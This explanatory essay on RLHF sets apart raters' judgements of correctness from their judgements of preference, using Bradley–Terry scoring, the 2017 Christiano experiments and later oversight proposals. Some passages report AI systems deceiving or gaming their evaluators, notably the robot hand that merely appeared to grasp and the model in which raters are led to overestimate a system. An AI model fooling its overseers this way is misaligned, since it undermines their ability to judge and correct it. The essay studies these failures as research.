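# Judging correctness and judging preference: two meanings of verification in training AI on human feedback

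## What it means to check an answer: errors and preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A rater (also called a labeler, annotator or evaluator) compares two outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to steer the system towards outputs that raters would choose. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers apply it to many kinds of writing, including jokes, poems, summaries, medical explanations and computer code.

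A rater's choice between two answers can identify the correct one or express a preference. Suppose a rater sees "348 + 275 = 623" beside "348 + 275 = 613" and picks 623. The same rater then reads two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, taken from Nathan Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, and picks the one in rhyming couplets. The data records both choices as "A beat B". But picking 613 would have been a mistake, which anyone could show by doing the addition, while picking the other poem would only have reflected a different taste.

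### Could the rater be wrong?

A *correctness judgement* is about a fact that does not depend on what the rater thinks, so the rater can be mistaken. A *preference judgement* is about what the rater likes or wants, so the verdict itself sets the standard. One can tell which kind a rating is by asking whether the rater could be wrong, and what would show it. Adding the numbers again would show whether the rater was wrong about the sum, running the program would do so for a piece of code, and reading the original article would do so for a claim in a news summary. The goldfish rating is a preference judgement, because the only thing to check it against is the rater's own liking.

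The test needs some care because people can also make errors when stating preferences, such as misreading or pressing the wrong key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which set the pattern for modern RLHF, allowed for a constant rate of error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. When the question is which output the rater liked, only the rater can say whether an answer was a slip, but a wrong answer to a sum is still wrong even if the rater keeps defending it.

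People's first choices are not always the ones they would stand by. A *considered preference* is what a person would prefer after learning the relevant facts and reflecting. The standard is still the person's own, but their first pick may not meet it. One can check by giving them the facts and some time, then asking again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency of that size shows that many recorded picks are unstable, but not what the raters would have preferred on reflection.

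Some questions about taste are also questions of fact. A rater who answers "Which joke do you find offensive?" gives a preference judgement, or something close to one. But a survey could answer "Which joke would most people find offensive?", so a rater can get it wrong. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that raters can supply evidence about both facts about the world and facts about a community's views.

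Many ratings combine the two kinds of judgement. In a *mixed task*, the quality of an answer depends partly on facts and partly on preference. A summary, for example, should be both true and pleasant to read. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a rater compares the reply "Paris" with a longer one adding that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater prefers the longer reply. The rater can make only one choice, even though the accuracy of the date is a matter of fact and the appeal of the extra detail is a matter of taste.

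### The scorer who can be mistaken

A rater's verdict can be final without being right, though the two are easy to confuse. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used an example from sport to separate them in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), in response to the claim that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is.

Hart observed that players of a game can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, the score becomes, in a sense, whatever the scorer says, because a player's objection no longer changes the result. But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

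Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is whatever the scorer chooses to award. The scorer's rulings are final there too, but it is meaningless to ask whether they are correct. A cricket player who calls out the score is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer, whereas a player in scorer's discretion can only predict what the scorer will say.

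Comparing sums is like scoring cricket, while comparing poems for one's own pleasure is like scorer's discretion, with each reader as scorer. Mixed tasks are like real rules, which Hart held to have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain fringe where the official has to choose. In *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Shiner reads Hart as accepting that judges have discretion and denying only that it turns their work into scorer's discretion. Similarly, a rater's freedom to prefer a chatty summary to a dry one does not extend to deciding what the article reported.

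Hart adds that some bad rulings don't change the game, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket.

### How picks become training

RLHF has three main steps. Raters first compare outputs. The developers then use those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which takes any output and returns a single number, higher for outputs that raters would be more likely to choose. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive. Christiano and colleagues noted that using human feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, whereas a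 reward model can extend a limited set of comparisons to outputs no person has seen.

Lambert's *RLHF Book* describes RLHF as one of several training stages in current practice. Developers usually begin by training a language model on examples of good answers. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, many also use a *verifiable reward*, a score computed by a mechanical check, such as comparing the answer with a known one, running a test suite or using a proof checker. A reward model instead learns to predict how a scorer would judge an answer.

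A reward model predicts how raters would score an answer. For poems, that may be all anyone wants, because the only standard is the raters' own judgment. But a sum has a correct answer regardless of what raters think. If they regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will give that wrong answer a high score.

### Is judging easier than producing?

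RLHF is attractive partly because people can often judge outputs they could not have produced. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. Researchers use the term *generation–verification gap* for the general claim that judging an output is easier than producing it. Lambert states it strongly, writing that people and models can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

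Finding an error in an answer can take much less work than producing the answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but moments to check. He also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The first property he lists as making a task verifiable is "objective truth", which he explains as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. But agreement doesn't make an answer objectively true, since a whole panel can accept the same wrong sum, or love the same poem even if there is no fact about which poem is better.

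In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) object to treating the gap between producing an answer and checking it as a single gap. They distinguish at least three. The factual gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it, which is why "What is the capital of France?" is harder than "Is Paris the capital of France?" The computational gap is between finding a solution and checking it. The aesthetic gap is between producing good work and appreciating it, as when a reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could never write it. They say that outputs in this third case resist objective measurement.

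Davidson and colleagues studied factual verification. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers later retrained the models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. So a model can learn to verify answers before it can produce them and still verify some wrongly. The researchers could see the error because they had invented the facts and knew which answer was current.

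Creative writing has no correct answer to check against, so a researcher who wants to measure the gap has to supply a standard. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap using a function Q that scores the quality of each output from 0 to 1. Let G be the average Q of a single output from a model, and let V be the average Q of the output the same model picks as the best of its N attempts. The gap exists if V − G is greater than zero for some N.

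In arithmetic, Q could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For short stories, Motwani and colleagues used the score a stronger model, GPT-5.2, gave against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. They had small models choose among their own stories, and GPT-5.2 favoured the chosen story over an unselected one more than half the time, by a margin that grew with N. This is good evidence that the small models' rankings tend to agree with GPT-5.2's. A judge with other tastes might have found a smaller gap, or none. The researchers also trained a model on such self-judgements, and human evaluators preferred its output to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is more direct evidence of what people liked.

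Judging is plausibly easier than producing for both sums and poems, but for different reasons. Judging correctness is easier when there is a check that takes less effort than the work and catches the mistakes. Picking the poem one likes is easier than writing it partly because, barring slips, a person cannot get the choice wrong. The ease of picking a favourite is no reason to expect raters to notice a false statement. Considered preferences fall somewhere between the two, since a person can pick instantly and later regret the choice.

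The word "verifier" can hide the difference between judging correctness and judging preference. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why it helps to train a separate reward model when it contains no information beyond the comparisons it was trained on. They find most support for the explanation that, on problems with a generation–verification gap, learning a good scoring function from the comparisons is easier than learning directly how to write well. They call the reward model the verifier and the system in training the generator. Their argument applies to any scoring function simple enough to learn, whether its scores track correctness or preference.

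### One formula for both

To turn picks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives every output a score, r, and makes the chance that one output beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. In Bradley and Terry's notation, each item has a positive "worth", and A wins with a probability equal to A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. The formula above follows if r is the logarithm of worth. To fit the model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

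Statisticians have long used the formula for both matters of fact and matters of taste. Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons* (1982), credits Zermelo with first proposing it in 1929 for chess, where a win is a fact about the game rather than an opinion. Agresti (1992) introduces it with examples of wine-tasters judging which chardonnay is preferable and fashion designers judging which fabric is softer. Bradley notes that responses may be preferences or orderings by an attribute such as sweetness or whiteness, but he "loosely" calls them all preference judgements.

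The formula fits both kinds of judgment because it describes only how often raters choose each item, so the meaning of a score depends on what they are comparing. A large difference in score between two poems means that most raters like one more, while a large difference between a right answer and a wrong one means that the error is easy to see. If 99% of raters reject "7 + 5 = 13", the correct answer scores 4.6 higher. If hurried raters split evenly between a correct 900-digit sum and a copy with one wrong digit, the two score the same, although the copy is just as incorrect as "7 + 5 = 13".

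In an example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley repeats in his survey, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Pork from one diet won one comparison out of ten with one judge and seven out of ten with the other. Both judges may have been right if they were saying which pork they liked, but if they were saying which had more salt in it, at least one of them was probably a poor judge of salt. The table of wins would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from the table alone whether a judge made a mistake.

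### Seven raters out of ten

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and seven pick A. The score difference that predicts a 70% win rate for A is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. Fitting a reward model to this pair would push the score difference toward 0.85, whatever the two answers contained.

Now let A and B be two answers to a sum, exactly one of them correct. Assume that each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the correct one, and that before the vote A and B were equally likely to be right. The probability of these ten votes, seven for A and three for B, is proportional to 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ if A is correct and 0.3⁷ × 0.7³ if B is correct. The ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁴, so the odds in favour of A are about 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 97%. With a hundred raters and the same 70–30 split, the exponent rises from 4 to 40 and the odds exceed a hundred trillion to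 one. If A is correct, the raters who picked B were mistaken, and a developer loses nothing by overruling them.

If A and B are poems instead, the votes express taste. When 70% of people prefer A, the other 30% are worse served by it, but they haven't made a mistake that more votes could correct. Adding raters makes the estimate of that share more precise but leaves the share itself at 70%. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is about 14 percentage points with ten raters and about 1.4 with a thousand.

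For the poems, then, 0.85 is a fair measure of what the developer asked about. It is less useful for the sum, where it gives a 70% chance that the next rater will pick A. The developer wants to know whether A is correct, and the same votes make that 97% likely. On the logarithmic scale of the scores, the evidence for A adds up to 3.39, or 0.85 for each of the four votes by which A leads. Fitting a win rate gives only 0.85 because it does not add up the evidence from those votes.

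The 97% figure assumes that the raters make errors independently and that each is right 70% of the time. Raters who share the same mistake do not supply independent evidence, however many there are. The 70% must be estimated separately from the vote, for instance from questions whose answers are already known. If the raters were right only 30% of the time, the same seven votes for A would make B the likely answer.

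### Choosing raters and counting votes

Decades ago, food scientists were already using different people to detect differences between products and to judge which product consumers prefer. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, describes panels that detect whether two products differ, for example after a change of packaging. Three to ten good judges are better for this than a larger untried panel. Candidates were usually screened with the triangle test, in which a taster receives three samples and names the odd one out. The test has a right answer, and a guesser finds it a third of the time. In one worked example, Bradley aims to reject candidates whose true success rate is below 40% and accept those above 65%. Panels for consumer preference are large and untrained, and have to represent the people who will buy the product, including those who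 would fail the triangle test.

Coyne draws similar conclusions about RLHF. He distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgements to new cases, providing evidence, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. A rater who extends the designers' judgements can be wrong, because the designers can overrule the answer. A rater who gives evidence about facts can also be wrong, so a developer should look for expertise and can treat agreement between raters as a good sign. A majority vote is defensible there, for the reason the sum illustrates. If the aim is to learn what a population likes, Coyne recommends using representative raters and reporting percentages rather than a single winner. He warns against using agreement to measure quality in this case, since people's tastes will probably differ. Raters with authority may also decide by majority vote, but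 the justification is then that the procedure is fair.

Instructions to raters often don't specify what role they should play. Coyne cites InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Truthfulness is a matter of correctness, but helpfulness depends partly on what the user wants, and harmlessness could refer to company policy, community standards or the rater's own view. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters in RLHF studies so often disagree. He recommends splitting the rating into separate questions, then choosing the raters and counting the votes for each question according to the role it requires.

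## The 2017 experiments: game scores, a backflip and a robot hand

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems to play video games and move simulated robots by having people choose between short video clips. In their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they used the same method for tasks where they could check ratings against a score and tasks where the person giving the ratings set the goal.

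### Games and robots with a hidden score

The first tasks were seven Atari games and eight exercises for simulated robots. Each had a built-in score, such as the points in a game. The researchers hid the score from the system and blacked out the part of the Atari screen that displays it. The system had to learn the goal from raters, who watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell".

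Most of the raters were contractors, who spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. They made 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. The researchers also ran the training with a synthetic rater, a program that always picked the clip with the higher score. Comparing its results with the human raters' results gives some idea of how much human mistakes matter.

On most of the robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. On most of the Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the weaker results might be due to contractors making errors, disagreeing with one another and working at an uneven pace. The human and synthetic results can be compared only roughly, because the researchers trained one system per task with human raters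 but averaged three or five runs with the synthetic rater.

Human raters did badly on Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The system they trained never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Yet a Qbert comparison can have a right answer. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) show two Qbert clips and say the right-hand one is better because it scores points. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), found that a reward model trained on human choices did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, a difference anyone can check by counting the tiles. A reward model trained on synthetic choices did.

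### The contractors' instructions

The contractors' instructions, printed in an appendix to Christiano and colleagues' paper, were to "select the one in which better things happen". The instructions also listed good and bad events for each task, so "better" did not simply mean whatever the rater liked. In BeamRider, a shooting game, hitting an enemy ship was good and getting hit was very bad. A contractor who picked a clip because they enjoyed seeing the player's ship get hit would have been wrong. In Coyne's terms, the contractors were extending the designers' judgement to new cases.

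The contractors' instructions did not always match the score. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they had to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright and use speed only to break ties. The score also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than the instruction, which is apparently why people clearly outperformed the synthetic rater on this task. A contractor could therefore follow the instructions perfectly, disagree with the score and still help the system earn a higher score.

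Something similar happened in Enduro, a racing game in which the aim is to overtake other cars. A system that starts by driving at random rarely overtakes, so it learns little from the score. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the system they trained beat one that learned from the score with the same algorithm. Some of their answers were probably wrong if the question was which clip earned more points, but the same answers may have been right if it was which clip showed better driving.

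Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, treat these as two different models of what a rater compares. The usual model adds up the points earned during each clip. Theirs uses *regret*, which measures how far the play in the clip fell short of the best possible play. In a game without chance, it is

regret = value of the starting position − (points earned in the clip + value of the final position),

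where the value of a position is the number of points the best play could still collect from there. Suppose two clips start from positions worth 10 points. In one, the player earns nothing but ends in a position still worth 10, so the regret is 0. In the other, the player earns 1 point and ends in a position worth only 2, so the regret is 7. A rater counting points picks the second clip, and a rater judging the play picks the first.

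Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than points did. They did not test Enduro, but their result makes it plausible that the human raters there were judging the driving. If so, the human feedback was more useful than the synthetic rater's, which was free of errors but addressed a narrower question.

Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate two reasons human labels might lead to a low score: the rater makes a mistake, or the rater wants something other than the score. They observed mistakes in 5–10% of human labels, which did little harm in most games. They also found games where the rater's preferences differed from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the system became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about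 scoring points, so the labels sometimes rewarded the system for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

Comparing these labels with the score cannot show that a rater is wrong to dislike deaths. But the rater presumably didn't want a player that hardly moves. A person can see clearly what happened in every clip, judge each one sincerely, and still end up with behaviour they would reject. So even a person's preference between clips is an uncertain guide to what they want from the whole game.

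### A backflip and an even race

The second set of tasks had no score. The researchers taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a system to keep level with other cars in Enduro. They gave the feedback themselves, judged the results against a goal stated in words, and published videos.

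The method was meant for tasks whose goals are hard to express in code. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a script can easily check who has won at chess or Go, but that most real goals, such as carrying on a good conversation, are too complicated to write down that way. Christiano and his co-authors gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

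Judging these tasks involved facts as well as taste, even though the tasks had no score. In ordinary Enduro, the instructions told raters to favour overtaking, while in a version called "even mode" they told raters to favour neither overtaking nor being overtaken. A clip in which the car passes another is therefore good in one version and bad in the other. The choice between the two goals is a preference, and neither choice is a mistake. But in both versions the rater has to see correctly whether the car overtook, which a program could in principle check by measuring the distance between the cars.

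Judging a backflip involves both correctness and preference. Anyone watching the video can check whether the robot turns all the way over backwards and lands upright, but how high it should jump and how smoothly it should land are matters of taste. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to get the same behaviour without raters. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which rewarded the robot for rotating backwards, and more so if it was higher off the ground. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human choices.

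Both robots could do a backflip, so OpenAI was expressing a preference between two successes. Someone who preferred the hand-coded flip would not be wrong. Elegance was not part of the stated goal, but the person comparing clips may have favoured it without having to define it. This is an advantage of learning from preferences, although the evidence for it here is the opinion of the people who built the system.

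The early comparisons left even more room for taste. The robot began by moving at random, so the rater had to say which of two clips came closer to a backflip when neither contained one. One person might favour the clip with more rotation and another the clip with the higher jump. Like Hart's rules, the word "backflip" has an uncertain fringe where its meaning does not settle the case, although a forward roll is clearly not a backflip.

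### Defining a task and making errors

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they used human feedback "to define the task". Yet they also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater would answer at random, which implies that raters make errors. It may seem odd that raters could be wrong about a task that their own answers define.

For the backflip, the rater's answers can define the goal and still include mistakes, because an answer given by mistake can fail to express the goal the rater has in mind. In the tasks with a hidden score, the answers defined the task only for the system, which had no other information about the goal. The researchers knew the score and could check whether the system had learned the right task.

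The allowance for errors changes the Bradley–Terry formula slightly. If P is the usual probability that a rater picks clip A, the new probability is

0.9 × P + 0.05.

The rater is assumed to follow the usual formula nine times out of ten and otherwise to pick either clip with equal chance. The predicted chance of picking clip A therefore never exceeds 95%, however far ahead its score is. If A leads by 6, the usual formula gives a rater picking B about once in 400 comparisons, so a single slip would put strong pressure on the reward model to change its scores. With the allowance for random choices, the predicted rate is about once in 19, and a slip has much less effect on the scores.

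The allowance for rater error works for mistakes that favour either clip equally often, but not for mistakes that raters regularly make about the same kind of clip, because their answers then look like a consistent preference.

### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI reported a mistake of this kind in a task where a robot hand had to grasp an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. OpenAI illustrated the case with an animation but did not report how often raters were fooled.

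The raters and the researchers both wanted the robot to grasp the object. The raters made a factual error about whether the hand was holding it, so a better view solved the problem without anyone changing their mind about the goal. White lines would not have helped with the rater who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, because that rater had seen the deaths correctly.

The hidden scores for the robot tasks originally included a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching can't see torques directly, and concluded that scores including it did not represent human preferences well. But people can care about things they can't see, and the owner of a real robot may well object to strain that wears out its motors. Removing the penalty made the score a fairer test of the raters, but it did not show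 that torque was unimportant to them.

In his interview with Wiblin, Amodei described the method as a bit of progress on one safety problem and mentioned another that remained, AI systems tricking people.

### A preference applied to a belief

A rater who watches a clip has to work out what happened before deciding how good it was. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put both steps into the Bradley–Terry formula. In their model, the rater considers everything that might have happened in a clip, multiplies the value of each possibility by how likely it seems, and adds up the results. Call this total V. The chance of picking clip A over clip B is then

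P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))).

The number β describes how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher total. When β is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with V as the score.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. In clip A, the hand is in front of the object and seems to hold it. In clip B, the hand plainly misses. Neither clip shows a real grasp, so both are worth 0, and a rater who knew this would pick each half the time. But if the rater thinks the chance of a grasp is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, then V is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With β equal to 1, the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%.

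The staged grasp can even beat a real one. If a third clip shows a real grasp at an angle that leaves the rater only 60% sure, the staged clip leads by 0.3 and wins about 57% of the time, even though the rater values only real grasps. Training on such comparisons would push the system towards staged grasps.

Making raters more consistent does not help. If β is 10 instead of 1, the rater picks the staged grasp over the plain miss more than 99.9% of the time. Adding raters who watch from the same camera angle mostly adds people with the same false belief. The 10% allowance for random answers doesn't help either. If 69% of raters pick the staged clip, the ordinary formula gives it a lead of 0.8, but the formula with the allowance gives it about 0.9, because it counts some of the votes for the plain miss as random answers.

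Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. If training finds the behaviour that looks best to raters, and this isn't the behaviour that is really best, then compared with the best behaviour it must make raters overestimate the system more, give up some real value so that they underestimate it less, or do both. The staged grasp makes raters overestimate the system more. A robot that kept turning a grasped object towards the camera, instead of putting it where it was needed, would give up real value so that raters underestimated it less.

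A developer could use the same model to learn from mistaken ratings. If the developer knows that the rater believed the hand was holding the object, the approval is good evidence that the rater values grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the rating to the behaviour the rater believed had occurred, rather than to what the system did. The developer can then combine the preference shown by the rating with their own knowledge of the facts.

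Two of their examples show what this requires. In the first, a child called Alice scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The researchers assume that these are the only features that matter and that Alice perceives them correctly. They can then work out from her scores alone that she likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Her taste is the standard, so they only need to find out what it is.

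In the second example, a person evaluates computer code and misses a security flaw in one of the samples. The ratings therefore contain no information about what the person thinks of security flaws, and they are as consistent with a function that rewards flaws as with the person's real values. Adding a sample in which the person notices the flaw solves the problem, even though they still misjudge the other one. But the developer has to know which flaws the person noticed, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a rater's beliefs exactly. They suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but had not yet tested this.

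## The written safety argument, 2018 to 2024: evaluation is easier than production

Developers stopped a robot hand from fooling its raters by adding thick white lines, but they have no such simple fix when an AI system writes a research paper or a large program that the raters don't understand well enough to judge. From 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind argued that people could still keep such systems under control, because judging work is easier than producing it. Their examples mix judgments about what is true with judgments about what the judge likes.

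### What the user intends

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create AI agents that behave as their user intends. They proposed training a reward model on the user's feedback, then training the agent to score well on that model. The user supplies the goal, and the agent works out how to reach it. They based this plan on two assumptions.

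Assumption 1 is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues noted that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning works well on fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, when there are enough labelled examples. The user's feedback here is a preference judgement, because the standard is the user's own intentions. The reward model can still be wrong, because it makes a prediction about the user.

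Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". It is less clear whether this evaluation means judging correctness or preference. "Correct" suggests a matter of fact, but Leike and colleagues count behaviour as right when it matches the user's intentions, and the user is the final authority on those. They explain "easier" as taking less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or as something like the formal notion of difficulty in computer science. None of these definitions covers how often the evaluator makes a mistake.

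They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much work as producing it. They say the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This reasoning fits a question like "Is this bridge safe?" but not "Do you like this poem?", because readers need no explanation to check their own answer. The exception therefore suggests that they had correctness in mind when they wrote about evaluation.

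They considered one agent with one user, leaving aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of different users. This is a reasonable way to simplify a technical problem, but it hides the difference between errors and tastes. When two users disagree about an output, a developer has to ask whether one of them is mistaken, a question that doesn't come up with a single user.

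### Checking a round trip

To support Assumption 2, Leike and colleagues cited complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A computer can efficiently solve problems in the class P and efficiently check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

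Their example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given a map of 20 towns with roads between some of them, the task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the towns and confirming that the map shows a road for each of the 20 stages. Finding a trip is much harder. There are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips, and although some methods are much faster than trying them all, the worst-case time for every known method grows exponentially with the number of towns.

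In the analogy, the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user applies a test, φ, which x either passes or fails. The agent's task is to make this statement true:

∃x. φ(x), or "there is some x that passes the test".

Leike and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the user's evaluation is binary, like φ, but the analogy needs more than that. The test of a round trip is quick, stays the same whoever applies it, and never passes a wrong answer. These properties put the problem in NP. The belief that P and NP differ is no evidence that judging a research paper has them too.

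A reader's verdict on a novel may change on a second reading, and another reader may disagree. A developer could still define φ as "this reader approves of the novel today", which is a fixed test and easy to apply. But an agent that passes it has only found something this reader approves of today, which may be enough for a novel but would not be enough for a bridge.

### A fantasy novel and a research paper

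Leike and colleagues accepted that people cannot evaluate some outcomes without help. The user may find machine code too technical or a corporate network too complex, and a new gene in an ecosystem may have effects that appear only much later. In each case the user does not know the facts.

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* as a solution. The developers first train an agent on a task that the user can evaluate alone. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, which can help evaluate the next one. The helping agent might, for instance, summarise a large amount of data or solve a sub-problem that the user has separated from the rest. They compared this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below them.

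One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot and character development, check the spelling and assess the flow of the prose. A plot summary or a spelling check can be wrong, but the reader decides whether the story is enjoyable. An assistant that assesses the flow of the prose has to apply somebody's taste, ideally the user's.

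Another example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant reviews whether the agent performed the experiments correctly, whether the paper reports the results accurately, and whether it is clear, novel and interesting. How interesting a paper is depends partly on the reader, but whether an experiment was done correctly does not. Leike and colleagues pointed out that peer reviewers routinely assess research with much less work than the research took. This is good evidence that reviewing is easier, but it doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss.

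When the assistants fail to mention a flaw, the user will still notice dull dialogue on reading the novel, but may read the whole paper without finding out that an experiment had no proper control group. Leike and colleagues warned that an agent may do anything with an aspect of the task that nobody assesses. They suggested having another assistant look for omissions, and left open whether small mistakes would grow as one agent helped to train the next.

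### Alaska or Bali

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping a human judge by training two AI systems to debate each other. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The idea rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they described as something to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a judge asks two AI systems where to go on vacation. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. That seems to settle the matter for Alaska, but the second system replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side gives up, because the judge may feel sure of an answer and still be missing something.

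The judge likes warm weather throughout. Only the judge's beliefs about the passport change, and those can be wrong, so a choice of destination can be a mistake even when the taste behind it is not. A person who chose Bali without knowing about the passport would have expressed a sincere preference but might have ended up at home.

Irving and colleagues also analyzed debate using complexity theory, replacing the human judge with an efficient algorithm that labels a statement true or false. They proved that with such a judge and perfect debaters, debate could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that includes all of NP and is probably much larger. Suppose the question is how many primes there are among the first 2¹⁰⁰ whole numbers. One debater gives a total for the whole range and for each half. If the total is wrong, the total for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent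 points to that half. They then split that half in the same way. After about 100 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

This result is striking for matters of fact, because the judge does little more than add some numbers and make one small check. It depends on there being a true count of primes, whatever the judge's opinion. The holiday debate can reach a checkable fact about the passport office, but the traveller decides how much warmth matters. Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only".

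### Answers people would give after reflection

The holiday example appears again in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which Irving and Askell called for experiments on how well people judge. When one system objects that Bali is too hot, the other appeals to the judge's taste, replying, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge is the best authority on whether that is true.

Irving and Askell recognised that a rating of "better or worse" combines facts with values. Their examples of better statements for a system to make include "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain". Both are factual, although the second reports people's tastes. Irving and Askell held that developers cannot cleanly separate facts from values when building a model of what people want.

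They also expected people to give wrong answers. A rater may be biased, or may not know enough medicine and law to say whether an injury resulted from malpractice. Designing the best transit system may need more thought than one person can give it. They argued that the idea of a right answer is still meaningful in these cases, and suggested defining it as the answer the person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this idealized form of considered preference *reflective equilibrium*.

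Under this definition, a rater can be wrong about which transit system they want. But the standard is still their own, since only a better-informed version of them could overrule them. Nobody can consult that version, so the definition offers no practical way to catch the error. Irving and Askell doubted whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and expected some disagreements to remain even after people reached it.

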